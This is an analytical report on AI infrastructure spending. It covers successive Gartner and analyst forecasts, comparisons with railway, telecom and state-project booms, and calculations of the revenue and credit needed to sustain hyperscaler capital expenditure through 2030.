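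**Spending unrelated to AI.** *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) reports that Amazon's $220 billion includes spending on robots and satellites. Its cloud division, Amazon Web Services, accounted for $51.1 billion of the third-quarter total, or about 65%. Even that amount includes ordinary cloud computing, which Amazon does not report separately from AI.

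Microsoft's fiscal year starts in July, so the quarter that ended in September 2026 was the first of its fiscal 2027. Chittum (2026) makes clear in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* that the $170 billion is for the calendar year. It is therefore not directly comparable with the figures in Microsoft's annual report for fiscal 2026, which covers only six of the same months.

In July, Microsoft lengthened the period over which it writes off its data centers, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Extends Data Center Lifespans to Soften AI Buildout Costs* (2026). The change lowers its yearly depreciation but not its capital expenditure.

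Private companies publish little about their spending, so forecasters of worldwide totals have to estimate it and often cannot check the estimate afterwards.

### Gartner's successive editions

Gartner revises its forecast of AI spending every few months. The table gives its totals in trillions of dollars. The figures from the September 2026 edition come secondhand from Gibson (2026), *AI spend soars to unprecedented levels*.

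| Edition | Spending in 2025 | Spending in 2026 | Spending in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 1.48 | 2.02 | |
| January 2026 | 1.76 | 2.53 | 3.34 |
| May 2026 | 1.76 | 2.60 | 3.49 |
| September 2026 | about 1.8 (from the growth rate) | 2.7 | |
| November 2026 | | 2.75 | 4.05 |

The forecast for 2026 rose by 36% in all. The forecast for 2027 rose by 4.7% between January and May and by another 15.9% between May and November.

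The largest revision, a 25% increase in the forecast for 2026, came between September 2025 and January 2026. Gartner (2026), the January edition, also raised the figure for 2025 by 19%, although most of that year had already passed when the September edition appeared. Applying September's growth rate of 37% to the new 2025 figure gives $2.40 trillion for 2026. The higher 2025 figure therefore accounts for three-quarters of the revision, and faster expected growth accounts for the rest.

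Gartner had also changed its categories. The September 2025 edition split software into two categories, and the January edition had new ones for cybersecurity, data and development platforms. The biggest change was in AI services, which kept its name but whose 2025 figure rose from $283 billion to $439 billion. Companies are unlikely to have bought that much more consulting in four months, so Gartner probably widened its definition. Services account for just over half of the revision to the 2026 total.

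The later revisions differ because the categories barely changed between January and November 2026. The forecasts for 2027 are below, in billions of dollars. The November figures are from IT之家.

| Category | January edition | November edition | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | 1,748 | 2,397 | +37% |
| Services | 761 | 746 | −2% |
| Software | 636 | 649 | +2% |
| Agents and assistants | not listed | 67 | new |
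| Five smaller categories | 191 | 190 | −1% |
| Total | 3,337 | 4,050 | +21% |

The only new category is agents and assistants. Gibson reports that Gartner moved some of these products out of software in September and added consumer products it had not counted before. Even if the category's $67 billion were all new to the forecast, it would account for less than a tenth of the $713 billion increase, and the forecast would still have risen by 19% without it.

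Infrastructure accounts for 91% of the increase. Apart from infrastructure and the new category, Gartner's forecast for 2027 has hardly changed since January. The hardware figures have changed much more. For example, the forecast for AI servers in 2026 rose from $330 billion in September 2025 to about $430 billion in January and $528 billion in November.

Gartner's separate forecast of all information technology spending suggests that the hardware revisions are real. It has a category for data center systems, whether or not they run AI. In February, Gartner (2026) expected spending in this category to grow by 31.7% in 2026, to $653 billion. In April, Gartner (2026) expected growth of 55.8%, and in July, Gartner (2026) forecast $822 billion, 26% more than in February. The estimate for 2025 rose by only 2% over the same months, so a wider definition is unlikely to explain much of the change.

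Higher prices explain some of Gartner's upward revision. Lovelock said in September that demand for AI infrastructure was "inelastic" to the rising cost of memory, meaning that buyers kept ordering as prices rose. A forecaster could therefore have predicted the number of servers correctly and still underestimated spending. Gartner doesn't publish how much of its revision comes from prices.

### Early estimates against results

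Wall Street's estimates are easier to test than Gartner's, because the companies later publish what they spent. Goldman Sachs compared the two in *Why AI Companies May Invest More than $500 Billion in 2026*, published in December 2025. At the start of both 2024 and 2025, analysts' average estimate implied that the hyperscalers' spending would grow about 20% that year. It grew more than 50% both times.

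By then, the average estimate for 2026 was $527 billion, including Oracle. The October guidance from Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta totals at least 37% more than that, even without Oracle.

Alphabet is an extreme case. In its *2025 Q4 Earnings Call*, Alphabet said it would spend $175 billion to $185 billion in 2026. Earlier forecasts had been around $120 billion, according to *Alphabet Forecasts 97% CapEx Surge to $175–185B for AI Buildout, Shares Fall*. Alphabet later raised its range to $180 billion to $190 billion, and in July to $195 billion to $205 billion. S&P Global (2026) reported that analysts expected $187.8 billion on average just before the July announcement. That average was within Alphabet's existing range but below the new one, which suggests that analysts were largely following the company's guidance.

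Guidance is much more reliable by October, when companies have already paid for much of the year's equipment and ordered most of the rest. In October 2025, Amazon expected to spend about $125 billion that year, according to CRN's *Amazon Q3 Results* (2025), and it spent $128 billion. Alphabet expected that month to spend $91 billion to $93 billion, according to Reuters' *Alphabet hikes capex again after earnings beat on strong ad, cloud demand* (2025), and it spent $91.4 billion.

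Forecasts from the start of the boom were also too low. In August 2023, Goldman Sachs published *AI investment forecast to approach $200 billion globally by 2025*. The bank's 2026 estimates allow a rough check. Subtracting the $1 trillion for 2026 from the cumulative $1.8 trillion leaves $0.8 trillion, almost all of it for 2023 to 2025, or an average of about $270 billion a year. Spending was rising steeply, so the figure for 2025 must have been higher than that. The forecast was therefore too low by at least a quarter of the actual amount, and probably by much more, although the two estimates used different methods.

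### Microsoft's late deliveries

In October 2026, Microsoft lowered its capital spending guidance for calendar year 2026 from $175 billion to $170 billion. It had expected more computing capacity from outside suppliers, but some contracts for AI chips slipped to the first half of 2027, according to 金融界's *部分GPU算力合同延期，微软下调2026年资本开支预期至1700亿美元* (2026). Its third-quarter spending was also lower than analysts had predicted.

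Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, told analysts that "we still have demand that exceeds supply", and revenue from Azure, the company's cloud business, grew by 48%. Microsoft expects its spending to grow faster in the first half of 2027 as the delayed capacity arrives.

IREN, which sells AI cloud services, also fell behind. It moved its target of more than $4 billion in annualized revenue into 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Reports $45.2 Billion in Capital Spending and Delayed Capacity Deliveries* (2026). Its AI cloud revenue for the quarter was $200 million, or $800 million annualized, so it still has to grow about fivefold to reach the target.

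The cut is only 3% of Microsoft's budget, but it is a useful example of a forecast that was too high because suppliers could not deliver on time. A forecaster who looked only at demand would have missed it. Similar delays could make a forecast for 2026 too high and one for 2027 too low.

### Whether the 2027 forecast is also too low

Forecasts have been too low for three years, and there is some reason to expect them to be too low again. Companies have tended to raise their spending plans during the year, and analysts have tended to wait for them to do so before raising their forecasts. Between January and November 2026, Gartner raised its forecast for 2026 by 8.6%. The same percentage increase to its November forecast for 2027 would bring that forecast to about $4.4 trillion.

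But the same few companies, responding to the same demand for AI and the same shortage of memory chips, caused nearly all of the misses. The misses are therefore not independent, and three years of them in a single boom are closer to one piece of evidence than to three.

Forecasters have also begun to expect faster growth. In January, Gartner expected AI spending to grow by 32% in 2027, and by November it expected 47.5%. If it had changed only its estimate for 2026 and kept the January growth rate, its 2027 forecast would be about $3.6 trillion, or $0.4 trillion lower than it is now. Because the new forecast already assumes faster growth, there is less room for spending to exceed it again.

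Forecasts that assume slower growth than the year before are too low while growth accelerates, and they can be far too high when spending falls. Spending has not fallen since 2024, so forecasts from this period can't be used to judge how well forecasters would spot a fall. Amazon and Meta cut their capital expenditure in 2023, which shows that even large companies can do so within a year.

Forecasters also underestimated spending on hardware more than spending on the use of AI. Gartner's forecast for infrastructure in 2027 has risen by more than a third, while its forecasts for services and software that year have stayed almost flat. The record is good evidence that forecasters underestimated how much the largest companies would build, but much weaker evidence that they underestimated how much customers would pay to use AI.

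## Comparisons with railways, electricity, telecoms and state projects

AI spending has not yet fallen, so the evidence on what happens to assets, investors and users when a boom ends has to come from earlier booms. Goldman Sachs estimates that companies will invest about 1.8% of US output in AI in 2026. Telecom investment at the peak of the internet boom was a smaller share of output, and British railway investment in 1847 was about four times the AI share.

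### British railways

Private individuals paid for nearly all of Britain's railway network. Their spending peaked in 1847 at £43.9 million, or 7.3% of GDP (Andrew Odlyzko, *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*, 2010). That was more than twice what the country spent on its armed forces. Odlyzko estimated in *Technology manias* (2008) that the Railway Mania of the 1840s cost about £200 million, or 40% of a year's GDP, and that investors lost about a third of it.

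Railway investors had expected far too much traffic. Railways earned £6 million in 1845, and the proposed plans implied annual revenue of about £60 million by the early 1850s, more than 10% of GDP. Actual revenue in 1852 was £15 million. Revenue per mile of track fell by 27% between 1845 and 1848 because new lines opened faster than traffic grew.

Railway promoters forecast demand by hiring "traffic takers" to count the people and goods already moving by road and canal along a proposed route. This worked very well in the 1830s, but it did not allow for several new lines competing for the same traffic. The railway manager Edward Watkin later described a traffic taker who counted the sheep at a country fair, assumed the same number would travel every day of the year, and doubled or trebled the figure to allow for growth, which implied that the line would pay 15% from sheep alone.

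Construction continued for years while share prices fell, because shareholders had already put in so much that finishing a line for a small return was better than abandoning it. Charlotte Brontë's shares in the York and North Midland Railway fell from a high of £120 to £20. Some economists argue that the earlier prices were not irrational, since dividends, growth and risk can explain them, but the shortfall in revenue is not in doubt.

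The network lasted, and by 1905 railways in Britain and Ireland earned £109.4 million a year, or 6% of GDP. The investors of 1845 had imagined 20,000 to 30,000 miles of track by about 1850. Britain eventually reached 24,000 miles, but only in the early 1920s.

An earlier railway boom, in the 1830s, turned out well for investors. Spending reached about 2% of GDP in both 1838 and 1839. Odlyzko (2010), in *This time is different*, compares the total to $2 trillion in an American economy of $15 trillion, or roughly 13%. Construction cost about twice what investors had first agreed to pay. Judged by share prices, the boom looked like a failure in January 1840, when the £18.0 million invested in a group of major lines, excluding the three best, had a market value of only £14.9 million. But by July 1847 the established railways were paying average dividends of 7.3%, when government bonds yielded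 about 3%. This success encouraged the much larger and less successful boom that followed.

### American railroads and electricity

American railroad investment was spread over a longer period. It averaged 2.4% of GDP in the 1870s and 1880s, according to the Bloomberg columnist Justin Fox in Advisor Perspectives (2025), who used a historical series by the economist Melville Ulmer. Investment came close to 6% of GDP near the start of that period and fell to 0.3% in the depression after 1893. Twenty years at 2.4% add up to about 48% of one year's GDP.

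The railroads had help from governments and borrowed heavily. When they had more bonds to sell than investors wanted to buy, many went bankrupt, causing one of the biggest banks in New York to fail. The panic of 1873 followed, as EconoFact's *Tracking the AI Boom* (2025) recounts.

Railroad users did much better. A study by the economists Richard Hornbeck and Martin Rotemberg, summarized by the technology policy think tank ITIF (2020), found that doubling a county's access to railroads raised its manufacturing productivity by 43.2% between 1860 and 1880, and that US GDP in 1890 would have been 25% lower without railroads. Americans still use some of the railroad infrastructure that existed in 1873.

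Electrification is harder to compare. The economics newsletter Apricitas (2026) asserts that AI investment is far above the peak of the electricity buildout, but gives no figure for electricity. In the United States, private utilities paid for most of the early network, and the federal government later helped extend it to farms. When Samuel Insull's heavily indebted group of utilities collapsed in 1932, its shareholders suffered large losses, but the power stations kept supplying customers.

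### The Manhattan Project, Apollo and the interstates

Taxpayers paid for the big American state projects. *Build it and they will prompt* (2026), an online compilation, puts the cost in 2025 dollars at $33 billion for the Manhattan Project, $309 billion for the Apollo moon program and $640 billion for the interstate highways. The highway figure is plausible, because Odlyzko gives the original cost as $129 billion over 35 years, or about $450 billion in 2009 dollars, and consumer prices have risen by about half since then.

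Published peak-year figures for these projects are less reliable. Tunguz, in *Just how much are we spending on AI?*, gives 0.9% of GDP for the Manhattan Project, 0.7% for Apollo and 2.0% for the interstates, and all three look too high:

- The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion in total, which was itself about 0.9% of one wartime year's output. Its share in the peak year must have been lower.
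- The Apollo figure matches the entire budget of the space agency NASA in 1966, and Apollo was only part of that.
- The interstates cost an average of $3.7 billion a year, well under 1% of output for most of the period. A figure of 2.0% probably covers all American road building.

None of these state projects had shareholders or needed to earn a profit, so they offer little evidence about what happens to investors in a boom. Drivers still use the interstates, but Apollo left much less behind, mainly launch sites and technical knowledge. Its funding was already falling before the first moon landing in 1969.

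### The telecoms boom

The internet boom of 1996 to 2001 is the closest precedent, because private companies built computing and communications infrastructure based on a forecast of demand. *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast* (Slok, 2026) puts the peak in telecom investment at 1.2% of US GDP, in 2000. Estimates of the total vary with what they include. Odlyzko puts investment in the telecom bubble at $150 billion, or 1.5% of one year's GDP. *Build it and they will prompt* gives $850 billion in 2025 dollars, roughly what all telecom investment would total over five years at 1% of GDP a year.

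Executives, analysts and officials repeated the false claim that internet traffic was doubling every three months or every 100 days. Dreazen's *Wildly Optimistic Data Drove Telecoms to Build Fiber Glut* traced the claim to UUNet, a subsidiary of the telecom company WorldCom. A 1997 paper by another company quoted UUNet's chief scientist, and the US Commerce Department repeated the claim in a 1998 report, with WorldCom as its only source.

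Traffic did grow that fast briefly in 1995 and 1996, when web browsers brought the public online. After that it roughly doubled each year. People familiar with UUNet told Dreazen that the company routinely counted the capacity of its cables as traffic. WorldCom denied intending to mislead and said the number had always referred to capacity. Odlyzko (2010), in a message to a mailing list for network operators, agreed that UUNet's executives had mostly been talking about capacity, and only on their own network.

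Simple arithmetic could have shown that internet traffic did not keep doubling every three months in the late 1990s. At that rate, traffic grows 16-fold in a year and almost 17 million-fold in six years. Odlyzko's *Internet growth* applies this rate to the 15 terabytes a month that the main US internet network carried at the end of 1994. By the end of 2000, each of 500 million users would have needed about 1.5 million bits per second, day and night. Most of them had modems that carried at most 28,000 bits per second, and used them for less than an hour a day.

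The forecasters' second mistake was to apply the internet's growth rate to the entire long-distance network, of which the internet used only a tenth at the end of 1997. The first two columns below come from Odlyzko's *What caused the telecom crash*, and the last is calculated from them.

| Use of US long-distance networks | Share of bandwidth, end of 1997 | Yearly growth | Size at end of 2001 (1997 total = 1) |
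|---|---|---|---|
| Voice calls | 45% | 10% | 0.66 |
| Private data lines | 45% | 40% | 1.73 |
| Internet | 10% | 100% | 1.60 |
| Total | 100% | | 3.99 |

Demand therefore grew about fourfold in four years. Over the same period, companies increased the total miles of fiber fivefold, and new equipment that sent many colors of light down one strand raised the capacity of each fiber about 100-fold, so potential capacity grew about 500-fold. If demand across the whole network had doubled every 100 days, it would have grown about 25,000-fold, far more than even the expanded network could have carried.

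Deseret News reported in June 2001 that companies had spent $35 billion in two years on 100 million miles of optical fiber worldwide, and that only 5% of the fiber in the ground was active. A year later, Dreazen cited an estimate that 2.7% of fiber in the United States was active. Bandwidth prices fell by an average of 65% a year for two years, to about an eighth of their earlier level.

These percentages overstate the waste somewhat. Carriers build for peak traffic and keep some strands in reserve, as Lightwave's *Is too much fiber not enough?* pointed out at the time. *Excessive(?) Entry of National Telecom Networks, 1990-2001* (Hogendorn, 2004) separated the routes that companies owned from those they leased or swapped with one another, and concluded that there was too much leasing and swapping but that the physical building was not excessive. However, it measured route miles, and a company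 could lay far more fiber than anyone needed along a sensible route. Neither reserve strands nor shared routes would explain why prices fell so far.

The low prices ruined companies that had borrowed to build. Defaults on high-yield American corporate bonds reached a record $97.9 billion in 2002. Telecom companies accounted for about 57% of the defaulted dollars in the first three quarters, and their bondholders recovered an average of 16 cents on the dollar. Global Crossing and WorldCom were among the companies that went bankrupt. Powell (2002), then chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, told the US Senate in *Financial Turmoil in the Telecommunications Marketplace* that nearly 500,000 telecom workers had lost their jobs in two years and that shareholders had lost about $2 trillion.

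Some telecom companies left bankruptcy without their debts and could charge less than their rivals. If capacity matched demand in 1997, it was about 125 times demand by the end of 2001. Demand that doubled each year would take seven years to catch up, and demand that grew 40% a year would take about fourteen. Unused fiber stays usable that long, and carriers still use cable from the boom. In 2008 Odlyzko nevertheless judged about $100 billion of long-distance fiber a waste, apart from some indirect benefits. The network's later usefulness doesn't show that the spending was worthwhile, because companies could have laid much of the fiber years later, when they needed it.

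### How the booms compare in size

Goldman Sachs estimates American AI investment at $581 billion, or 1.8% of US output in 2026, which implies total output of about $32 trillion. The table uses that total to scale each boom to the present economy.

| Boom | Peak year, share of national output | Same share of US output in 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| British railways, 1830s | 2% | $0.6 trillion | 13% of a year's output, or $4 trillion today |
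| British railways, 1840s | 7.3% | $2.3 trillion | 40% of a year's output, or $13 trillion today |
| American railroads, 1870s and 1880s | Nearly 6% | $1.9 trillion | 48% of a year's output, or $15 trillion today |
| Manhattan Project | Below 0.9% | Below $0.3 trillion | $33 billion after inflation |
| Apollo | Below 0.7% | Below $0.2 trillion | $309 billion after inflation |
| Interstate highways | Below 2.0% | Below $0.6 trillion | $640 billion after inflation |
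| US telecoms, 1996 to 2001 | 1.2% | $0.4 trillion | $850 billion after inflation |
| AI in the United States, 2026 | 1.8% so far | $0.6 trillion | $1.8 trillion worldwide since 2022 |

The last column mixes inflation-adjusted costs with costs scaled by share of GDP because the sources do, and the two methods can give very different figures. The Panama Canal cost $375 million. *Build it and they will prompt* converts that to $12 billion in 2025 dollars, which reflects roughly what the money would buy in consumer goods. But Odlyzko notes that the cost was almost exactly 1% of American GDP in 1914, and 1% today would be $320 billion. Adjusting only for inflation makes old projects look small because the economy has grown so much. Share of GDP better measures how much a society gave up to build something.

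The ranking also depends on which spending counts. Telecom investment was only part of the technology boom of the 1990s. According to Fox in Advisor Perspectives, American investment in all information-processing equipment and software peaked at 4.6% of GDP in late 2000 and was 4.4% in the second quarter of 2025. AI investment had therefore passed the telecom peak while total technology investment was still below its 2000 peak.

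Slok also compares how fast spending rises in each boom. Analysts expect hyperscaler capital expenditure to rise from 1.4% of US GDP in 2025 to 3.1% in 2027, or about 0.85 percentage points a year. American housing investment rose by 0.5 points a year at its fastest, between 2002 and 2005, and telecom investment by about 0.15. Housing investment rose more slowly than AI spending but reached a higher level, 6.6% of GDP. Slok warns that spending could fall as quickly as it rose. Housing investment dropped from 6.2% of GDP to 3.0% in under three years, and a severe recession followed.

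### Correcting the 2026 figure

Slok's percentages, like most in the press, divide everything the hyperscalers spend anywhere in the world by the output of one country. The guidance from Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta for 2026 shows how much this matters:

1. The midpoint of their combined guidance is $730 billion, which is 2.3% of US output.
2. About 70% of hyperscaler capital expenditure is in the United States, the share that Epoch AI, a research group, uses in its own estimates. That leaves $511 billion, or 1.6%.
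3. Subtracting 2022 spending as the ordinary part unrelated to AI, as Goldman did, removes another $102 billion (70% of about $145 billion). The result is about $410 billion, or 1.3% of US output.

The third step is the least certain, because ordinary spending may have grown since 2022. Removing only Amazon's spending outside its cloud division instead, about 35% of its total, gives 1.4%. Both results are well below the uncorrected 2.3% but slightly above the telecom peak. They are lower than Goldman's 1.8% mainly because Goldman also counts other companies, such as Oracle and the neoclouds.

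Much of the equipment American companies buy for AI comes from Taiwan, Mexico and Malaysia. These imports count toward the companies' spending, but GDP excludes them. Apricitas found that, after subtracting imports, AI investment accounted for only 0.3 percentage points of the 4.4% annualized US growth in the most recent quarter it had data for.

### Whether this is the largest infrastructure project ever

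In July 2026, Gartner's John-David Lovelock called the buildout of AI computing capacity "the largest infrastructure project ever attempted by humanity". Gartner's press release gives no historical comparison to support the claim.

The claim is reasonable if spending is adjusted only for inflation, but wrong if it is measured as a share of national output. Companies will invest about $1 trillion in AI worldwide in 2026, more than the interstates cost over more than three decades. But at their peaks, the British and American railway booms were each at least three times as large a share of output as AI investment in the United States is now, and Goldman's figure of 2.5% for 2027 would still be well below those peaks.

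AI investment is about 0.9% of world output in 2026. Britain probably produced less than a tenth of the world's output in the 1840s, so its railway spending in 1847 was at most about 0.7% of the world total, but a fair comparison would have to include the other countries that were building railways. "Project" is also a loose term for the separate plans of competing companies.

Other recent comparisons have more specific problems. The Washington Times (2026) likened AI spending of 2.5% of GDP to the American railroad boom of the 1850s, but counted all capital expenditure by five companies as AI spending. Apricitas says AI investment is far larger than the broadband buildout, but its figure of 3.5% of GDP includes all software development and all business computers. The comparable figure for 2000 is closer to Fox's 4.6% than to the 1.2% for telecoms. The bank MUFG charts McKinsey's forecast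 of $5.2 trillion for AI data centers by 2030 beside the annual output of countries, and the forecast exceeds that of every country except the United States and China. But the forecast is a total for several years, and averages about $1 trillion a year, less than half of Brazil's annual output.

### Whether the analogy holds

AI chips lose most of their value within about four to six years, which is their clearest difference from railways and fiber. Willison (2025) quotes the analyst Paul Kedrosky, who wrote of AI data centers that "we aren't building century-long infrastructure". Investors in fiber lost their money, but the cable was still there when demand caught up seven or more years later. A chip bought in 2026 would be nearly worthless after that long. Only the buildings and power supply would last, and these make up about a third of AI infrastructure spending in Lee and Greenbaum's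 model. At that share, the long-lived part of American AI investment in 2026 is about 0.6% of output. An AI bust would therefore leave society with less than the railway and telecom busts did.

The short life of chips also has an advantage for the industry, because excess chips would become obsolete and a glut of computing should clear sooner than the glut of fiber did. Excess fiber did not wear out, so it held prices down for years.

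The new fiber companies depended on lenders and new shareholders almost from the start. The largest AI investors began the boom with very profitable businesses in advertising, software and cloud computing, so they can absorb losses that would have bankrupted Global Crossing. That protection has weakened, since three of the four largest had negative free cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. It also never applied equally to all of the investors. In the year to mid-2025, Oracle spent 46.5% of its revenue on capital expenditure, a higher share than WorldCom reached in the 1990s, according to Fox.

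In 2001 almost all the new telecom fiber was unused, while in 2026 cloud companies such as Microsoft report more demand than they can supply. This is good evidence that AI companies have not overbuilt so far, but much weaker evidence that they will need the capacity they have ordered for 2027 and later. British railways earned more per mile each year until 1845, just before the new lines opened. UUNet's chief scientist said in 1997 that "the capacity crunch is real", and at the time he may have been right. Shortages encourage many companies to build at once, each planning for the same customers.

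In most of the earlier private booms, users did better than the people who paid. EconoFact describes how this could happen with AI even if the technology works well. Competition would make AI a standard product, prices would fall, and the companies that use it would keep most of the benefit. But a gain for users doesn't prove that a boom was worth its cost. In *Are bubbles good, actually?* (Harford, 2025), Odlyzko says that Britain's third railway boom, in the 1860s, was a disaster for investors and that even its overall benefit to society is debatable.

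## Whether revenue and credit can sustain the spending

The companies that own AI data centers do not yet earn enough from AI to cover the cost of the equipment they are buying in 2026 and 2027, but their cloud revenue is growing fast enough that they could by 2028. Covering the larger purchases planned for 2028 to 2030 would take several more years of rapid growth. Most of the biggest buyers are spending more cash than they take in and raising the difference from lenders and shareholders.

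### What $1 trillion of equipment has to earn

Equipment pays for itself if it earns enough to cover depreciation, running costs (mainly electricity and staff) and the cost of capital. The cost of capital is the return that lenders and shareholders expect on the money still tied up in the equipment.

The table shows this calculation for $1 trillion of equipment. It uses Goldman Sachs' assumptions, reported by 赵 in *高盛测算：“AI第二阶段”的“资本缺口”要怎么补？*, that a gigawatt of AI capacity costs about $42 billion to build and $836 million a year to operate. At those prices, $1 trillion buys about 24 gigawatts. The annual cost of capital is 12% of the value the owner has not yet written off.

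| Average cost per year | Three-year life | Six-year life |
|---|---|---|
| Depreciation | $333 billion | $167 billion |
| Running costs | $20 billion | $20 billion |
| Cost of capital | $80 billion | $70 billion |
| Revenue needed | $433 billion | $257 billion |

Halving the equipment's life raises the revenue needed each year by 69%. Running costs have little effect by comparison. 张 reports in *AI资本开支冲向1.7万亿美元，回报要达到什么水平才算合理？* that Amazon told analysts its servers and network equipment break even after about three years and last five or six. If those servers became obsolete after three years, Amazon would recover its investment but make no profit.

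The example also shows why a sound investment can take in less cash than it uses for years. In the first year, the owner of the six-year equipment pays $1 trillion for it and $20 billion to run it, and earns $257 billion, leaving a shortfall of $763 billion even though everything is going to plan. A company that buys more equipment every year can stay short of cash for as long as its purchases keep growing.

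### Gartner's $8.5 trillion and Goldman's $300 billion

In October 2026, Gartner (2026) estimated that data center owners would need $8.5 trillion of revenue through 2030 to cover their announced capital spending and financing costs and earn a 12% return. It expects them to receive at most $3.6 trillion from AI, which leaves a gap of $4.9 trillion. *The AI boom is nearly $5 trillion short of paying for itself* (Hong, 2026) reports that Gartner does not expect owners to earn the 12% return before the end of 2032.

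Goldman Sachs' figure sounds far easier to reach. Its stock strategists wrote in September that the five largest American hyperscalers need about $300 billion of AI revenue a year to break even, as الاقتصادية's *إنفاق عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي مرشح لتجاوز 1.2 تريليون دولار في 2027* (2026) reports. A separate Goldman team, led by Eric Sheridan, built a model of six companies (the same five plus SpaceX) that gives nearly the same break-even figure. Its main steps, based on 赵's account, are:

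1. The six companies spend $1.73 trillion in 2026 and 2027. About 70% goes to computing equipment that lasts five years, and 30% to land and buildings, written off over 15 years. Depreciation comes to $276 billion a year.
2. The money buys about 41 gigawatts, which cost $34 billion a year to run. The companies therefore break even at roughly $310 billion a year, or about $0.9 trillion from 2028 to 2030.
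3. A 15% return after tax requires another $164 billion a year before tax. This raises the total to about $474 billion a year, or $1.42 trillion over the three years.

| | Gartner | Goldman, break-even | Goldman, 15% return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners | Worldwide | Six American companies | Six American companies |
| Capital spending covered | $7.5 trillion, 2025 to 2030 | $1.73 trillion, 2026 and 2027 | $1.73 trillion, 2026 and 2027 |
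| Revenue needed | $8.5 trillion through 2030 | $0.9 trillion, 2028 to 2030 | $1.42 trillion, 2028 to 2030 |
| Revenue per dollar of capital spending | $1.13 | $0.53 | $0.82 |

The estimates differ mainly because Gartner's covers more than four times as much spending. The two firms also allow owners different amounts of time to recover their money. Gartner's $8.5 trillion is only $1 trillion more than the capital spending itself, so it appears to charge the full price of equipment bought in 2029 and 2030 against revenue earned by the end of 2030, although most of that equipment would keep generating revenue well into the 2030s. Goldman charges only three years of depreciation, less than half of what its six companies will have paid.

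A rough recalculation, which neither firm made, applies Goldman's equipment lives and running costs to Gartner's spending, assuming that yearly spending rises from $0.5 trillion in 2025 to $1.85 trillion in 2030. With a 12% return on the value not yet written off, and ignoring tax, owners would need about $4.8 trillion through 2030. The gap would shrink from $4.9 trillion to about $1.2 trillion, but much of the problem would move to later years, because owners would enter 2031 with about $4.7 trillion of equipment and buildings still to pay off.

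Gartner's revenue estimate depends on how much of each customer's payment reaches the data center. Hong reports that Gartner expects sales of AI software, services and consumer products to reach $4.4 trillion by 2030, and no more than 30% of AI revenue to count toward the infrastructure. The $4.4 trillion must be for 2030 alone, because $3.6 trillion at a 30% share implies total revenue of $12 trillion. If data center owners received 40% of that total instead, they would get $4.8 trillion, enough to cover the recalculated need.

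It is hard to know what share of AI-related revenue goes to compute and infrastructure. These costs were about 58% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, but a consultant who uses AI to write reports spends a far smaller share of their revenue on AI.

Goldman's Sheridan model excludes leases, special-purpose companies and computing capacity rented from others. It also measures the 15% return against average annual spending of $863 billion, half of the $1.73 trillion invested. A 15% return on the full amount would require about $1.9 trillion of revenue over the three years. The revenue needed is probably closer to Goldman's figure, because the equipment will have lost much of its value by then.

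Chip life matters more. If the computing equipment lasted three years instead of five, yearly depreciation would rise by about $160 billion, which would raise the break-even point from $310 billion to about $470 billion.

Goldman's estimate also covers only the purchases of 2026 and 2027. It expects the six companies to spend another $4.14 trillion from 2028 to 2030, which would require a further $3.4 trillion in revenue at the same ratio of revenue to spending. Companies could therefore pass Goldman's test for 2026 and 2027 and still fail to earn a return on their later purchases.

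Goldman's strategists estimate that users would need to spend about $1 trillion a year on AI applications for both the hyperscalers and the application companies to earn good profits. That is more than either the $300 billion or the $474 billion figure, and about two-thirds of the roughly $1.5 trillion the world spends on all software in 2026.

### Cash, debt and borrowed customers

Free cash flow in the third quarter of 2026 was minus $33.5 billion at Amazon, minus $9.1 billion at Alphabet, minus $2.1 billion at Meta and plus $18.6 billion at Microsoft, according to *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (王, 2026). Temporary factors explain part of these figures. Alphabet paid a $5.2 billion fine to the European Union and built up a stock of its own AI chips to sell, though it would have had a shortfall even without the fine. Microsoft spent about $5 billion less than planned because suppliers delivered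 late, but it would still have had a surplus if they had delivered on time.

Amazon's problem has lasted longer. Chittum reports that its 12-month free cash flow fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion in a year. Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% the day after its results, their worst day in the company's history, although weak growth in its search business also worried investors.

S&P Global Ratings expects all six hyperscalers it covers to have negative free cash flow in both 2026 and 2027 and does not expect a recovery until 2029, according to Gibson. Microsoft's latest quarter suggests the company may be an exception.

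The companies are borrowing much of the difference. The Bank of England expects hyperscalers to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as in 2025 and about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings, according to Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). Morgan Stanley had earlier estimated, in a forecast 赵 cites, that corporate bonds would supply only about $200 billion for data centers worldwide from 2025 to 2028, less than the Bank of England expects hyperscalers to issue in 2026 alone.

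The Bank also puts the hyperscalers' debts and other commitments at just over $4 trillion. Much of this is not ordinary debt. EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026) explains that the total includes leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and backup facilities. A company that has promised to buy chips will receive them, but it may have to pay for them after demand has fallen. A guarantee costs nothing unless another company fails to pay.

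Some of the borrowing goes through special-purpose companies, which own a data center and borrow against the rent a hyperscaler has promised to pay. IEEE ComSoc's *Gartner* (2025) reports that Meta raised $27 billion this way, at an interest rate about one percentage point higher than on an ordinary bond. Meta therefore pays roughly $270 million more a year to keep the debt off its balance sheet. Having many such arrangements makes it harder for outsiders to judge how much a company owes.

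**Suppliers that finance their customers.** Three of Anthropic's compute suppliers are also its investors. Suppose a cloud company invests $10 billion in a developer, which spends the money on the cloud company's servers. The cloud company reports $10 billion of revenue and, if the service costs $6 billion to provide, a $4 billion profit. But no outside customer has paid anything, and the cloud company has $6 billion less cash and some shares in the developer. If the developer fails, the cloud company loses both a customer and its investment.

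This matters less for Anthropic than it once did because its revenue now covers nearly all its operating costs, but its future purchases still depend on revenue it does not yet have.

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November, describes AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". The Bank's main concern is that trouble in one market could spread to others, since banks, bond funds, private lenders and shareholders now have money in the same projects. It adds that demand for capital to fund AI may be pushing up interest rates around the world, which would make borrowing more expensive for governments and households too.

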